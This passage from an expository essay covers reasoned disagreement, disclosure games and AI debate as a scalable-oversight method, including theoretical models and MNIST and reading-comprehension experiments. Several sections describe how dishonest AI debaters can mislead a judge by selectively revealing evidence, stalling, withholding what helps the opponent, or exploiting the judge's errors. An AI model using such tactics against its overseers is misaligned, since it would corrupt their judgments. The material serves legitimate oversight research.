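In the paper's main example, agreement is fragile if the probability of surprising rates falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. The paper also proves that when the uncertainty is small enough, the two people's beliefs come very close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. Experts with a few dozen trials may therefore never reach the stage at which their beliefs separate. The simpler problem of a flaw that affects every trial in the same way seems more likely to matter to them.

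### Evidence interpreted through other beliefs

A likelihood ratio often depends on other beliefs. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from early astronomy, when scholars disagreed about whether the earth or the sun was at the centre of the universe. They could all see that the stars look the same size throughout the year. Those who thought the stars were fairly close expected them to appear to change size if the earth moved, so they took this as evidence that the earth stood still. Those who thought the earth orbited the sun believed the stars were too far away for its movement to make a visible difference, so they saw the observation as consistent with their view.

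Background beliefs can even make the same evidence move people in opposite directions. Suppose a regulator endorses a drug. Someone who trusts the regulator might give the endorsement a likelihood ratio of 3 and go from 50% to 75% confident that the drug works. Someone who suspects that companies bribe the regulator mainly to approve useless drugs might give it a ratio of 0.5 and fall from 50% to 33%.

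Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, a 2026 paper, argue that persuasion in such cases depends on first reaching agreement about the background belief. They analyse a simple model with a target claim, a piece of shared evidence, and a mediating belief through which the evidence bears on the claim. Two people agree on how probable the claim is if the mediating belief is true and if it is false. The gap between them is then:

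gap on the claim = (probability of the claim if the mediating belief is true − its probability if the belief is false) × gap on the mediating belief.

Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of working if a favourable trial is reliable and a 50% chance if it is not. After reading the trial, the proponent is 80% sure it is reliable and the sceptic is 30% sure, so the proponent gives the drug an 82% chance of working and the sceptic gives it 62%. This 20-point gap is 0.4 times their 50-point gap on reliability. If they narrowed the gap on reliability to 20 points, the gap on the drug would shrink to 8.

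Freeborn and colleagues' formula is correct, but it does not support their claim that narrowing the gap between two people's prior views of reliability guarantees a proportional reduction in their later disagreement. The reduction is not generally proportional, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds rather than probabilities. The later disagreement is sure to shrink if both people's new views of reliability lie between their old ones, but it can grow if both views shift in the same direction, even when they end up closer together. Both people in the model also apply the same likelihood ratio to the mediating belief, so they can never move in opposite directions. The paper relies on earlier work with more complicated networks of beliefs for that possibility.

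Freeborn and colleagues looked for evidence of their mechanism in 3,051 debates on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. One language model read part of each discussion and forecast whether the poster would award a delta. A separate process, also using language models, labelled the strategies in each reply. The researchers then used a regression to test whether the strategies predicted deltas, allowing each strategy's effect to vary with the forecast.

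Of the ten strategies, only conceding a point (a coefficient of +0.86) and building empathy (+0.39) were significant positive predictors. Deflecting attention (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and using logic and evidence (−0.16) were negative predictors. One poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job was better than an enjoyable one with lower pay. A reply that opened by attacking this reasoning failed. A successful reply first agreed that money helps up to a point, then argued that it matters less beyond that.

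The pattern fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism. Freeborn and colleagues had not yet controlled for the topic, the length of the reply or its place in the discussion, and had done only limited checks on the labels. They acknowledge that politeness could explain part of the result. A delta shows that someone changed their mind, not that the new opinion was more accurate. A debater who wanted only to win could make friendly concessions on either side of a question.

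### Whether one body of evidence allows more than one answer

In the low-dose example, the sceptic gave the first failed trial a ratio of 0.1 and the proponent gave it 0.5. Philosophers disagree about whether both could be rational. Defenders of uniqueness hold that a body of evidence supports at most one rational response to a claim, and permissivists deny this.

Definitions vary. Titelbaum and Kopec, who defend permissivism, compare Feldman's definition, that evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim, with Roger White's, that there is always exactly one rational attitude. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, separate permissivism about degrees of belief from permissivism about belief. One could hold, for example, that 85% is the only rational probability for the two regulators but that each may choose their own threshold for belief.

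Permissivism also has moderate versions, which allow one person to believe a claim while another suspends judgment on the same evidence, and extreme versions, which allow them to hold opposite beliefs. The experts at 29% and 67% are on opposite sides of 50%, so calling them both rational would require something like extreme permissivism.

Many people find permissivism intuitive. Walker quotes Gideon Rosen, who observes that when a jury divides over a difficult case, or palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, it doesn't follow that somebody is being unreasonable. Uniqueness is also a very demanding claim, because it covers every possible body of evidence. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* points out that a single permissive case would refute it.

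A more precise argument for permissivism starts with two people who have different but very reliable standards. They reach the same conclusion in 980 of 1,000 cases. In the other 20 they disagree, and each is right 10 times. Neither standard is better, so it seems rational to use either one, even though they sometimes give opposite answers.

This argument works best before the two people compare their answers. Once they find that they disagree, they are in the same position as Janice and Danny with their homework, and their records give no reason to prefer either answer. The argument therefore supports having different standards better than it supports keeping opposite beliefs after full disclosure.

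White's main argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits someone either to believe or to disbelieve a claim, then weighing the evidence carefully seems no better than taking a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, because either way the person ends up with a belief that the evidence permits. But we think weighing evidence is a better way to reach the truth than taking the pill, which suggests that the evidence does not permit both beliefs.

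Schoenfield replies that people do not choose their beliefs at random when they apply their own standards. Someone who thinks her standards are reliable has a reason to follow them and to refuse the pill. This reply answers White if that person is entitled to trust her own standards more than the alternatives. It is less convincing if she also accepts that the alternatives are just as reliable.

Another objection to permissivism concerns the limits of the permitted range. Suppose rationality allows any probability from 29% to 67%, but nobody is quite sure where the range ends. A person at 67% could move to 60% and be more confident of staying within it, so 67% looks like a worse choice than 60%, even though both are acceptable according to permissivism. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, answers an objection of this kind from Schultheis and argues that the matter depends on whether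 people should be certain that their own probabilities are rational.

If uniqueness is true, at least one of the experts has misjudged the low-dose trial, and a judge can sensibly ask which one. If permissivism is true, there may be no single correct weight for the judge to find, but the drug still either works or doesn't. Walker makes a similar point about philosophical disputes, where people want to know which position is true as well as whether everyone has reasoned properly. A judge who has to name a winner cannot just conclude that both experts are rational, and will probably favour the one whose standards are closer to the judge's own.

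### Hanson's argument that lasting disagreement is not about information

The economist Robin Hanson asks what could keep two people from agreeing if they had a common prior. Aumann's theorem concerns ideal Bayesians, and real people might disagree because they cannot do all the calculations. Hanson's *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics* studies "Bayesian wannabes", who try to reason like ideal Bayesians but make errors. Each wannabe's estimate is the one an ideal Bayesian would make from the same information, plus an error, so two wannabes may differ because of their priors, their information or their errors.

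Suppose the proponent and the sceptic are Bayesian wannabes with a common prior, and both know that the proponent's probability is 20 points higher than the sceptic's. Hanson's argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. Consider all the possible situations in which they would both know this. On average across them, the proponent's estimate is 20 points above the sceptic's.
2. The claim has a single overall probability across these situations. Without errors, both people's estimates would average out to that probability.
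3. Their average errors must therefore differ by 20 points.
4. If each thinks their own average error is about zero, each must think that the other has an average error of about 20 points.

They now also disagree about the size of an average error. Someone could in principle calculate this average without knowing which situation is real, so private information about the drug is irrelevant to it. Hanson compares this to a dispute between two people who have the same information but knowingly use different approximations of pi.

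Hanson published a version of the argument in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). It suggests that case A cannot fully explain a disagreement that persists between honest people who both know about it. The argument assumes a common prior, so the remaining disagreement is about computation, which is closer to case C than to case B. Without that assumption, different priors could also explain the disagreement. Sharing evidence can still help, since people who have just discovered that they disagree may well be missing some.

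*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) describes two extreme views on whether rational people can have different priors. Some theorists hold that any difference in priors is irrational, because beliefs should differ only when information does. Others treat a prior like a set of preferences, so that no prior is more rational than another. Cowen and Hanson avoid choosing between these views by asking which priors people accept in others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this sort of self-flattery in others, and Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements depend on it and are dishonest in that sense.

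The origin of a prior may also be a reason to doubt it. Suppose the sceptic trusts low-dose trials more than the proponent does only because they had different teachers, assigned by chance. If she agrees that this had nothing to do with whether the drug works, she seems to have little reason to prefer her own weighting. *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (Hanson, 2006) proves that Bayesians must have the same priors if they agree enough about where those priors came from and if each person's prior is consistent with their beliefs about its origin. The sceptic can escape this conclusion by claiming that she had the better teacher, but the experts can then discuss that claim, and evidence about the two teachers could bear on it.

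### How to classify a mixed dispute

Real disputes rarely fit one category. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to extract guests' reasoning from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and compare optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The models sorted each point of divergence by type and identified the "root" divergences, which would remain even if the others were resolved.

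The table gives the shares of root divergences that were about present or past facts, forecasts, and causes. The numbers in brackets are the shares one would expect if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Debate | Facts | Forecasts | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 19.0% (38.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 40.1% (28.6%) |
| Employment | 7.5% (33.8%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
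| Human relationships | 6.9% (34.2%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |

Disagreements about values and definitions seemed to play a larger part in the debate about relationships than in the other two, but that sample was small, and the amount by which they exceeded their expected share was not statistically significant.

The low figures for facts don't show that these speakers differ mainly in their standards. A forecast is a conclusion from evidence, and two people may make different forecasts because they have seen different evidence. Most of the speakers paired in the study never exchanged evidence with each other. Koçak and colleagues mention a project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and barely converged. Those experts came closer to sharing all their evidence, so their disagreement gives more reason to suspect a difference in standards, though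 it could also come from evidence they could not convey or from errors in reasoning.

The study also found that many apparent opponents do not contradict each other. In the debate about relationships, only about a quarter of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were incompatible. Any classification should therefore begin by checking that there is a disagreement at all. A reasonable procedure would be:

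1. Have the parties state the disputed claim in words that both accept, and check that they give it different probabilities or different verdicts.
2. Have them share their evidence, including the original records where possible, and note how far their odds move. This part of the dispute came from unshared evidence.
3. Have each party repeat the other's calculation using the other's priors and ratios. If the result is different, look for a mistake. This part came from errors in reasoning.
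4. Compare the remaining differences in priors, likelihood ratios, thresholds and rules about what counts as evidence.
5. Ask the parties to justify each difference. If a justification mentions evidence that the other party has not seen, return to step 2.

Suppose the sceptic knows about both trials and puts the odds at 0.4:1, or 29%. The proponent hasn't seen the failed trial and has mistakenly counted the published one twice because it appeared in two journals. The proponent's odds are therefore 4 × 4 = 16:1, or 94%, which is forty times the sceptic's odds. When the proponent sees the failed trial and gives it a ratio of 0.5, the odds fall to 8:1, or twenty times the sceptic's. Correcting the double count reduces them to 2:1, or five times the sceptic's. Unshared evidence accounted for a factor of two and the mistake for a factor of four. The remaining factor of five comes from how they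 weigh the failed trial, which the proponent gives a ratio of 0.5 and the sceptic 0.1.

The experts may disagree about this last factor because they have seen different records of past drugs, even though at step 4 it looks like a difference in standards. Perhaps the sceptic has in mind 100 drugs that worked, of which 8 failed a similar trial, and 100 that did not work, of which 80 failed. Dividing 8% by 80% gives her ratio of 0.1. The proponent may remember a different set, in which 40 of the 100 drugs that worked failed a similar trial, as did 80 of the 100 that did not, giving a ratio of 0.5. If they pool these records, 24% of the drugs that worked failed and 80% of the others did, so the ratio is 0.3. Both experts then move to 1.2:1, or about 55%, which resolves their disagreement and shows that it was an example of case A, although the unshared evidence was years old.

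The main difficulty with the procedure is that experts can honestly report that they have shared everything while still relying on evidence they could not list. They build up their sense of what a result means over a career, and may no longer remember most of the cases that shaped it. Defenders of uniqueness use the same possibility to explain away apparent examples of rational disagreement. According to *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, they can say that one side has evidence the other lacks, that one side has made a mistake, or that the evidence supports only an imprecise attitude that covers both sides' opinions.

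Finding the old records may not end the dispute. The experts could still disagree about which past trials were similar enough to count, and that judgement might depend on even older experience. The procedure can show that part of a dispute came from unshared evidence, but it cannot rule out that the rest did too.

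## Why opposed advocates may reveal what each would hide

A judge who cannot see the evidence depends on what the debaters disclose, and a debater who wants to win has a reason to leave out anything that hurts their case. Economists study this problem with disclosure games, in which an informed party may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) require every message to be true but let it be incomplete. A salesman whose drug helped 60% of patients could say so, say that it helped at least 40%, or say nothing, but he could not claim that it helped 70%.

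### Why a single advocate might disclose everything

Under some conditions, the salesman reveals everything even if nobody opposes him, a result economists call unravelling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) contain early versions of the argument.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and earns a commission that rises with the amount he sells. The buyer does not know these facts, and orders more when they expect the product to be better. Suppose the product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the salesman can prove the true figure.

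1. If no salesman ever proved the quality of his product, buyers would assume the average, which is 3. A salesman with a product of quality 4 or 5 would do better by proving it.
2. Once those salesmen disclose, silence means a quality of 1, 2 or 3, and buyers assume 2. A salesman with a 3 now gains by proving it.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, and buyers assume 1.5, so a salesman with a 2 discloses as well.
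4. Only a salesman with a 1 has no reason to speak, and buyers can tell from his silence what he is selling.

Milgrom's proof also covers vague and partial reports. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high. This means the buyer never underestimates a product. A rational buyer who understands how salesmen behave is also right on average, so they could overestimate some products only if they underestimated others. Their estimate must therefore be the same as it would be under full disclosure.

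The buyer in this argument assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as his report allows. The buyer must also take the report into account. If the buyer ignored every report, the salesman would have no reason to say anything informative, and neither could gain by being the only one to change. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant information.

The same reasoning can work in the drug case. Suppose the proponent is the only advocate, has disclosed the published trial, and knows the result of the unpublished one. As before, the unpublished trial had an 8% chance of failing if the drug works and an 80% chance if it does not. A judge who knows that this trial took place and that the proponent has the result can reason that the proponent would have disclosed a success, and can infer from the silence that the trial failed. The silence therefore has a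 likelihood ratio of 0.1, and the judge's probability that the drug works falls from 80% to 29%, as it would if they had read the report.

The judge can only do this if they know that there is something to disclose. If they think there is only a 20% chance that anyone ran a second trial, the probability of silence is 81.6% if the drug works and 96% if it does not. The ratio is 0.85, so the judge's confidence that the drug works falls only from 80% to 77%. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a financial adviser who can conceal some of an investment's characteristics because the investor does not know how many there are. Milgrom avoids this difficulty by assuming that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

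Unravelling can also fail when the judge has to give a verdict instead of a probability. Titova and Zhang point out that a seller with a very good product may not mind if buyers confuse it with a worse one, provided they still buy. For example, the full evidence might put a drug's chance of working at 90%, 60% or 30%, with each equally likely, and the judge might approve any drug above 50%. If proponents never disclose anything, the judge's estimate stays at the average of 60%, and the judge approves every drug, including the 30% one. The proponent of the 90% drug gains nothing by proving how good it is, so silence doesn't suggest that a drug is bad.

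### What an opponent adds

A judge facing a single advocate needs to know what evidence might exist and what the advocate wants, and must be suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advocates can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for this prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, though competition alone is not enough in general.

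Suppose a credulous judge weighs each piece of evidence correctly but never wonders what the debaters have left out. In the drug case, the proponent discloses the published trial, and the judge's estimate rises from 50% to 80%. The sceptic then discloses the failed trial, and the estimate falls to 29%, the same answer the judge would have reached by reading both trials. The judge did not need to know beforehand that a second trial existed.

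The argument works more generally if both debaters have all the evidence. If the judge's probability is higher or lower than the full evidence supports, one of the debaters would benefit from correcting it and can do so by disclosing everything. So if both debaters play well, the debate can only settle on the probability that the full evidence supports. An opponent also solves the problem of the 30% drug, because a sceptic would benefit from showing the judge how weak the evidence for it is.

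This protection depends on four premises, and the drug case shows what can go wrong without each of them:

- The judge can verify the evidence. If the sceptic could invent a failed trial, the judge would have to discount a real one. Some experimenters use quotations that software checks against the source text.
- The debaters have opposed interests. If the manufacturer paid both of them, neither would mention the failed trial.
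- Both debaters have access to the evidence. If only the proponent knew about the failed trial, the sceptic could not disclose it, and a credulous judge would stay at 80%.
- The debaters have enough room to speak. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable ones. His buyer allows for this by assuming that the other facts are no better than the weakest one presented. A credulous judge would not.

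The third premise is stronger than this example requires, since each debater only needed to know about the trial that helped their own side. In case A the proponent had never heard of the failed trial, but this did no harm because the sceptic knew about it.

The credulous judge must still interpret each item correctly. Carro and colleagues cite work showing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, although a more diverse jury may reduce that risk.

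### A model of debate as revealing features

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model of AI debate in which how much the debaters can say matters a great deal. In the model, a world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is a number, such as the probability that a claim is true, that depends on some of these features. Both debaters know every feature, but the judge knows only how probable each possible world is.

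The debate then has four steps:

1. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1.
2. The debaters take turns revealing the value of one feature, until each has revealed N of them.
3. The judge updates on the revealed features and forms an estimate.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins, and gains more the larger the difference between the two distances.

The judge in this model is credulous, because they ignore that the debaters chose which features to reveal. Kovařík and Carey assume the debaters never lie about a feature. The judge can check one feature per debate, so if a debater lied, the opponent could point to the lie and the judge could punish it. Since debaters want their answers to be close to the judge's final estimate, their best strategy is to predict what the judge will believe after both sides have argued as well as possible. The debate leads to the truth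 if this belief is correct.

If the answer to a question depends on no more than N features, the correct answer always wins, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

Debate is unfair on some questions because one side needs a longer argument. For example, a drug might be safe only if it passes eleven tests, while each debater can reveal only ten results and the judge thinks a drug has a 1% chance of passing any given test. The drug has passed all eleven. The proponent reveals ten passes, and the sceptic reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge has not seen the eleventh result, and so gives the drug a 1% chance of being safe.

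Other questions are unstable. If a light has several switches and flipping any of them turns it on or off, a judge who knows the positions of all but one is still at 50% on whether the light is on. If the judge instead expects nearly every switch to be off, but they are all on, each disclosure makes the judge confident of the opposite answer. The judge of the holiday debate similarly changed sides after each statement.

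A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey imagine an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely solution. For instance, the sceptic might reveal that a laboratory contaminated a batch of samples, and the proponent must then use a turn to reveal that the researchers replaced the batch. If each objection takes several turns to answer, the debate can end before the proponent has presented the main evidence.

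They suggest reversing the order of speaking to detect these failures. In their model, speaking last can only help a debater. If the judge would end at 70% when the proponent speaks last and at 40% when the sceptic does, the full-information answer must be at least 15 points away from one of these numbers. A large difference is therefore a warning that the judge's conclusion may be far from the truth.

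### Evidence scattered across many weak items

The model gives a more precise result when every feature is an independent piece of evidence about a single claim, as the trials in the drug case are, so that the likelihood ratios simply multiply. The best strategy for each debater is to disclose the N strongest items on their side, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge's error comes entirely from the items that nobody disclosed. In terms of odds:

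full-information odds = judge's final odds × the ratios of all undisclosed items.

The debate gives the right answer if the undisclosed items cancel each other out. It was right about the two trials because each advocate made one disclosure, which left nothing undisclosed.

Consider a different drug. The proponent has one large trial with a likelihood ratio of 5. The sceptic has ten small, independent studies, each with a ratio of 0.8. The judge starts at even odds and each side can disclose one item:

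1:1 × 5 × 0.8 = 4:1, or 80%.

All eleven items together give a different answer:

1:1 × 5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.54:1, or about 35%.

Both debaters told the truth and played as well as they could, and the judge weighed both items correctly. The judge's estimate is still 45 percentage points too high, and on the wrong side of 50%, because the proponent could fit their evidence into one disclosure and the sceptic could not.

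More rounds help, but slowly. After the first round, the proponent has nothing relevant left to disclose.

| Disclosures by each side | Judge's odds | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:1 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.2:1 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.64:1 | 62% |
| 7 | 1.05:1 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.84:1 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.54:1 | 35% |

A judge who has to name a winner would choose the wrong side after any debate in which each side makes fewer than eight disclosures. Reversing the speaking order can expose some bad debates, but it would miss these because the judge reaches the same number in either order. Passing that test therefore doesn't show that a debate was good.

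A less credulous judge could do better. Kovařík and Carey point out that if debaters disclose their strongest evidence first, later items can be no stronger than the ones the judge has already seen. By the second round, the judge can tell that the proponent has run out of evidence and that the sceptic has not. If the judge also knows that eight items remain, they can work out that the full evidence would put the drug between 35% and 76%. That judge should ask for more time instead of giving a verdict.

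Another solution is to let the sceptic summarise. Kovařík and Carey think it is probably critical that debaters can make high-level claims that their opponents can challenge. In their example, the judge can inspect only one pixel of a picture. One debater claims that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other replies that it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which the judge can check.

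The sceptic could similarly claim to have ten independent studies with a combined ratio of about 0.11. The proponent would have to accept this or pick out a study that does not support it, and the judge would need to read only that study. It might be harder to check whether the studies are independent. If they all relied on the same patients, their combined ratio could be much closer to 0.8 than to 0.11.

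*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) considers how to choose the rule that decides who wins. In one scenario, a politician consults two economists and can set up a game that reveals how many examples each had available compared with the other. For the second drug, the judge could use a rule of this kind to learn that the sceptic had far more studies to choose from, which would stay hidden if each side made only one disclosure.

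Short debates also work better if a few features matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey study a version in which each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the answer can vary by at most 1 overall, sixteen turns per debater are enough to reduce the error to 1/16, or about six percentage points. The sceptic's ten studies have no such order of importance, so leaving out any one of them does the same harm.

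### When the debaters know the same things

Kovařík and Carey give both debaters complete knowledge of the world. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, concludes that debate has no advantage when the debaters share all their knowledge. This seems hard to reconcile with Kovařík and Carey's conclusion.

Young compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns by criticising its own outputs against written principles. Young represents possible outputs as points in a many-dimensional space. Each model's knowledge is a flat region of this space, such as a plane, and the principles correspond to a direction. An output scores better the further it lies in that direction. A model can score 1 if its region contains the direction, but at most 0 if its region is at right angles to it.

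Let K be the best score that the better model can achieve alone, and let η (eta) measure the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. Young assumes that debate pools what the two models know. By Pythagoras' theorem, the best score from debate is then √(K² + η²), which gives:

advantage of debate = √(K² + η²) − K.

When K is 0.8, debate adds only about 0.006 to the score if η is 0.1, about 0.025 if η is 0.2, and 0.2 if η is 0.6, which brings the score to 1. So when the models are similar, doubling the private knowledge makes debate about four times as useful, though the gain is still small. When private knowledge is large compared with K, the gain grows roughly in proportion to it. Young treats models with the same training data as having identical regions, so η is zero and debate adds nothing.

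The formula also assumes that scores are linear, which Young admits is unrealistic for principles such as "be helpful, harmless, and honest". It requires the two models to represent outputs in a common space, the debaters to play optimally, and the judge to score every output perfectly. Young's definition of debate's best score already assumes that knowledge is pooled, so the formula gives an upper limit on what debate could add.

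Young distinguishes three regimes of knowledge. With shared knowledge, both models can already produce the best answer. With one-sided private knowledge, only one model knows the better answer, and it should disclose that answer because it would lose otherwise. With compositional private knowledge, the best answer combines something only the first model knows with something only the second knows. Young's example of the one-sided regime doesn't quite fit that regime, because both models have private knowledge that the best answer requires.

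Young's negative result concerns the compositional regime. Two debaters choose in turn whether to contribute private knowledge to a joint answer (generous) or argue for their own position (strategic). Suppose the joint answer scores 0.9 if both are generous, 0.6 if both are strategic, and 0.2 if they choose differently. Each debater receives this score, and a debater who is strategic also receives a bonus.

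With a bonus of 0.2, both debaters are generous. The first knows that the second will respond to generosity with generosity, because 0.9 is better than 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The first therefore gets 0.9 by being generous, compared with 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 if both are strategic. With a bonus of 0.4, the second would still respond to generosity with generosity, but the first prefers the strategic outcome, which gives it 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Both are then strategic, and the answer scores only 0.6. The change happens when the bonus exceeds 0.3, the difference between the answer's score when both are generous (0.9) and when both are strategic (0.6).

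Young concludes that combining knowledge may require weaker adversarial incentives than oversight does. Young's debaters have some reason to cooperate because they share the score of their joint answer. Debaters in the 2018 proposal's zero-sum game have no such shared score, so combining their knowledge may be harder.

The coded trial shows what can happen without this shared reward. The proponent knows that the red group received the drug, and the sceptic knows that the red group did better. If the sceptic discloses that result first, the proponent can reveal which group received the drug and win. If the blue group had received the drug instead, the proponent would have kept quiet, and a credulous judge would have stayed at 50%. Disclosing first can therefore only hurt the sceptic, and the same is true for the proponent. Both stay silent, even though their combined evidence would settle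 the question. A judge who knew what each debater could disclose might solve this by counting a missing reply against the debater who failed to give it, as Milgrom's buyer does with a seller's silence.

### What this means for two copies of one model

Young argues that self-play eliminates the advantage of debate, since neither copy knows anything that the other does not.

That conclusion depends on comparing debate, as Young does, with a single model whose outputs a perfect judge scores. Such a judge would already recognise the best answer, so a second debater could only help by knowing of a better one. In the debate proposal, the judge usually doesn't know things that both debaters know. Two copies of a model that have read both drug trials know the same things about the drug, but far more than a judge who has read neither. A single copy arguing for the drug might disclose only the published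 trial and leave a credulous judge at 80%. An identical copy arguing against it would bring the judge to 29%. The second copy helps because it has a different incentive, although it knows nothing extra.

In experiments, both debaters often read a text while the judge sees only the debate, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). That study defines judge accuracy as how often the judge is right when two identical copies of a model debate each other. Any improvement over the judge's own guess comes from knowledge that only the judge lacked. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's lead over consultancy tends to shrink when the judge can see the text, which suggests that part of that lead came from retrieving evidence.

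Young's prediction is about the other gap, between the debaters themselves. The most relevant evidence so far comes from a different kind of debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes it as models exchanging and revising their answers to improve a joint output. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that when such debates help, researchers most consistently credit differences between the models. It adds that debate for oversight succeeds most clearly when the debaters have information the judge lacks.

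Mixing models does not reliably help, though. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups of three small models usually scored between the best and worst single-model groups. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten agents that combined two models. On hard knowledge questions, a measure of what one team collectively knew fell from 74.7% to 65.0% when the agents debated, but rose to 81.3% when each agent corrected its own answers in isolation.

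These results are only weak evidence against Young, because the agents were trying to agree on an answer and had no weaker judge to persuade. Different models may also make the same mistakes. Young cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that frontier models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

Developers could give two copies different documents, so that only one has read the failed trial. This would not help with errors that both copies learned in training. If both overstate the size of the published trial, neither has a reason to look for the mistake, so neither will tell the judge about it.

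## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source

In theory, a judge who has not seen the evidence should learn more from two opposed advocates than from one. Researchers have tested this by giving debaters an image or a story and showing the judge only the parts the debaters choose to reveal.

### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues ran the first test on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image. Each names a digit, and one of them lies. They then take turns revealing one pixel until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it picks whichever of the two named digits fits the revealed pixels better. The debaters cannot lie about a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that make a 4 look like a 9. Both debaters are search programs rather than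 trained models, and they can test thousands of continuations on the judge before each move.

The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Part of this improvement comes from an easier task, since the judge chose among ten digits in the random condition and between two in the debate. Irving and colleagues partly compensated for this by letting the liar try all nine false digits and win if any of them worked. They also ran a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, and won if the judge's favourite among all ten was wrong. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are easier to compare with the random condition, and are higher by 15 and 11.5 percentage points.

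Many of the successful lies were claims that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the written strokes, so an honest debater could not refute a false 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a photograph that the judge couldn't see showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could make any claims they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel. If one debater falsely claimed that a certain spot was the cat's green eye, the other could reveal a pixel there to disprove it. If the other debater didn't, the judge could assume the claim was true. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they played it only informally. This suggests that the threat of one reliable check can deter debaters from lying, even though most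 of their claims are never checked.

### The first reading-comprehension studies

Later experiments used text, mostly from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Most of the passages they used were science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A judge can rarely guess what happens in an unfamiliar story, so any improvement should come from the debate. Of the four answers to each question, the researchers usually kept only the right one and a tempting wrong one.

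In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. At different times, they saw the story alone, the story with both sides' extracts, or the story with both sides' extracts and arguments.

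The extracts helped the judges, but adding the arguments did not. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

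The writers in that study did not reply to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals. They chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, again with access to the story. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant. A stricter scoring rule, which led judges to abstain more often when unsure, showed no benefit either.

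### Taking the story away from the judge

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The researchers used questions that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had got right with unlimited time. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was verbatim. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

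Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their final score was:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times they continued the debate.

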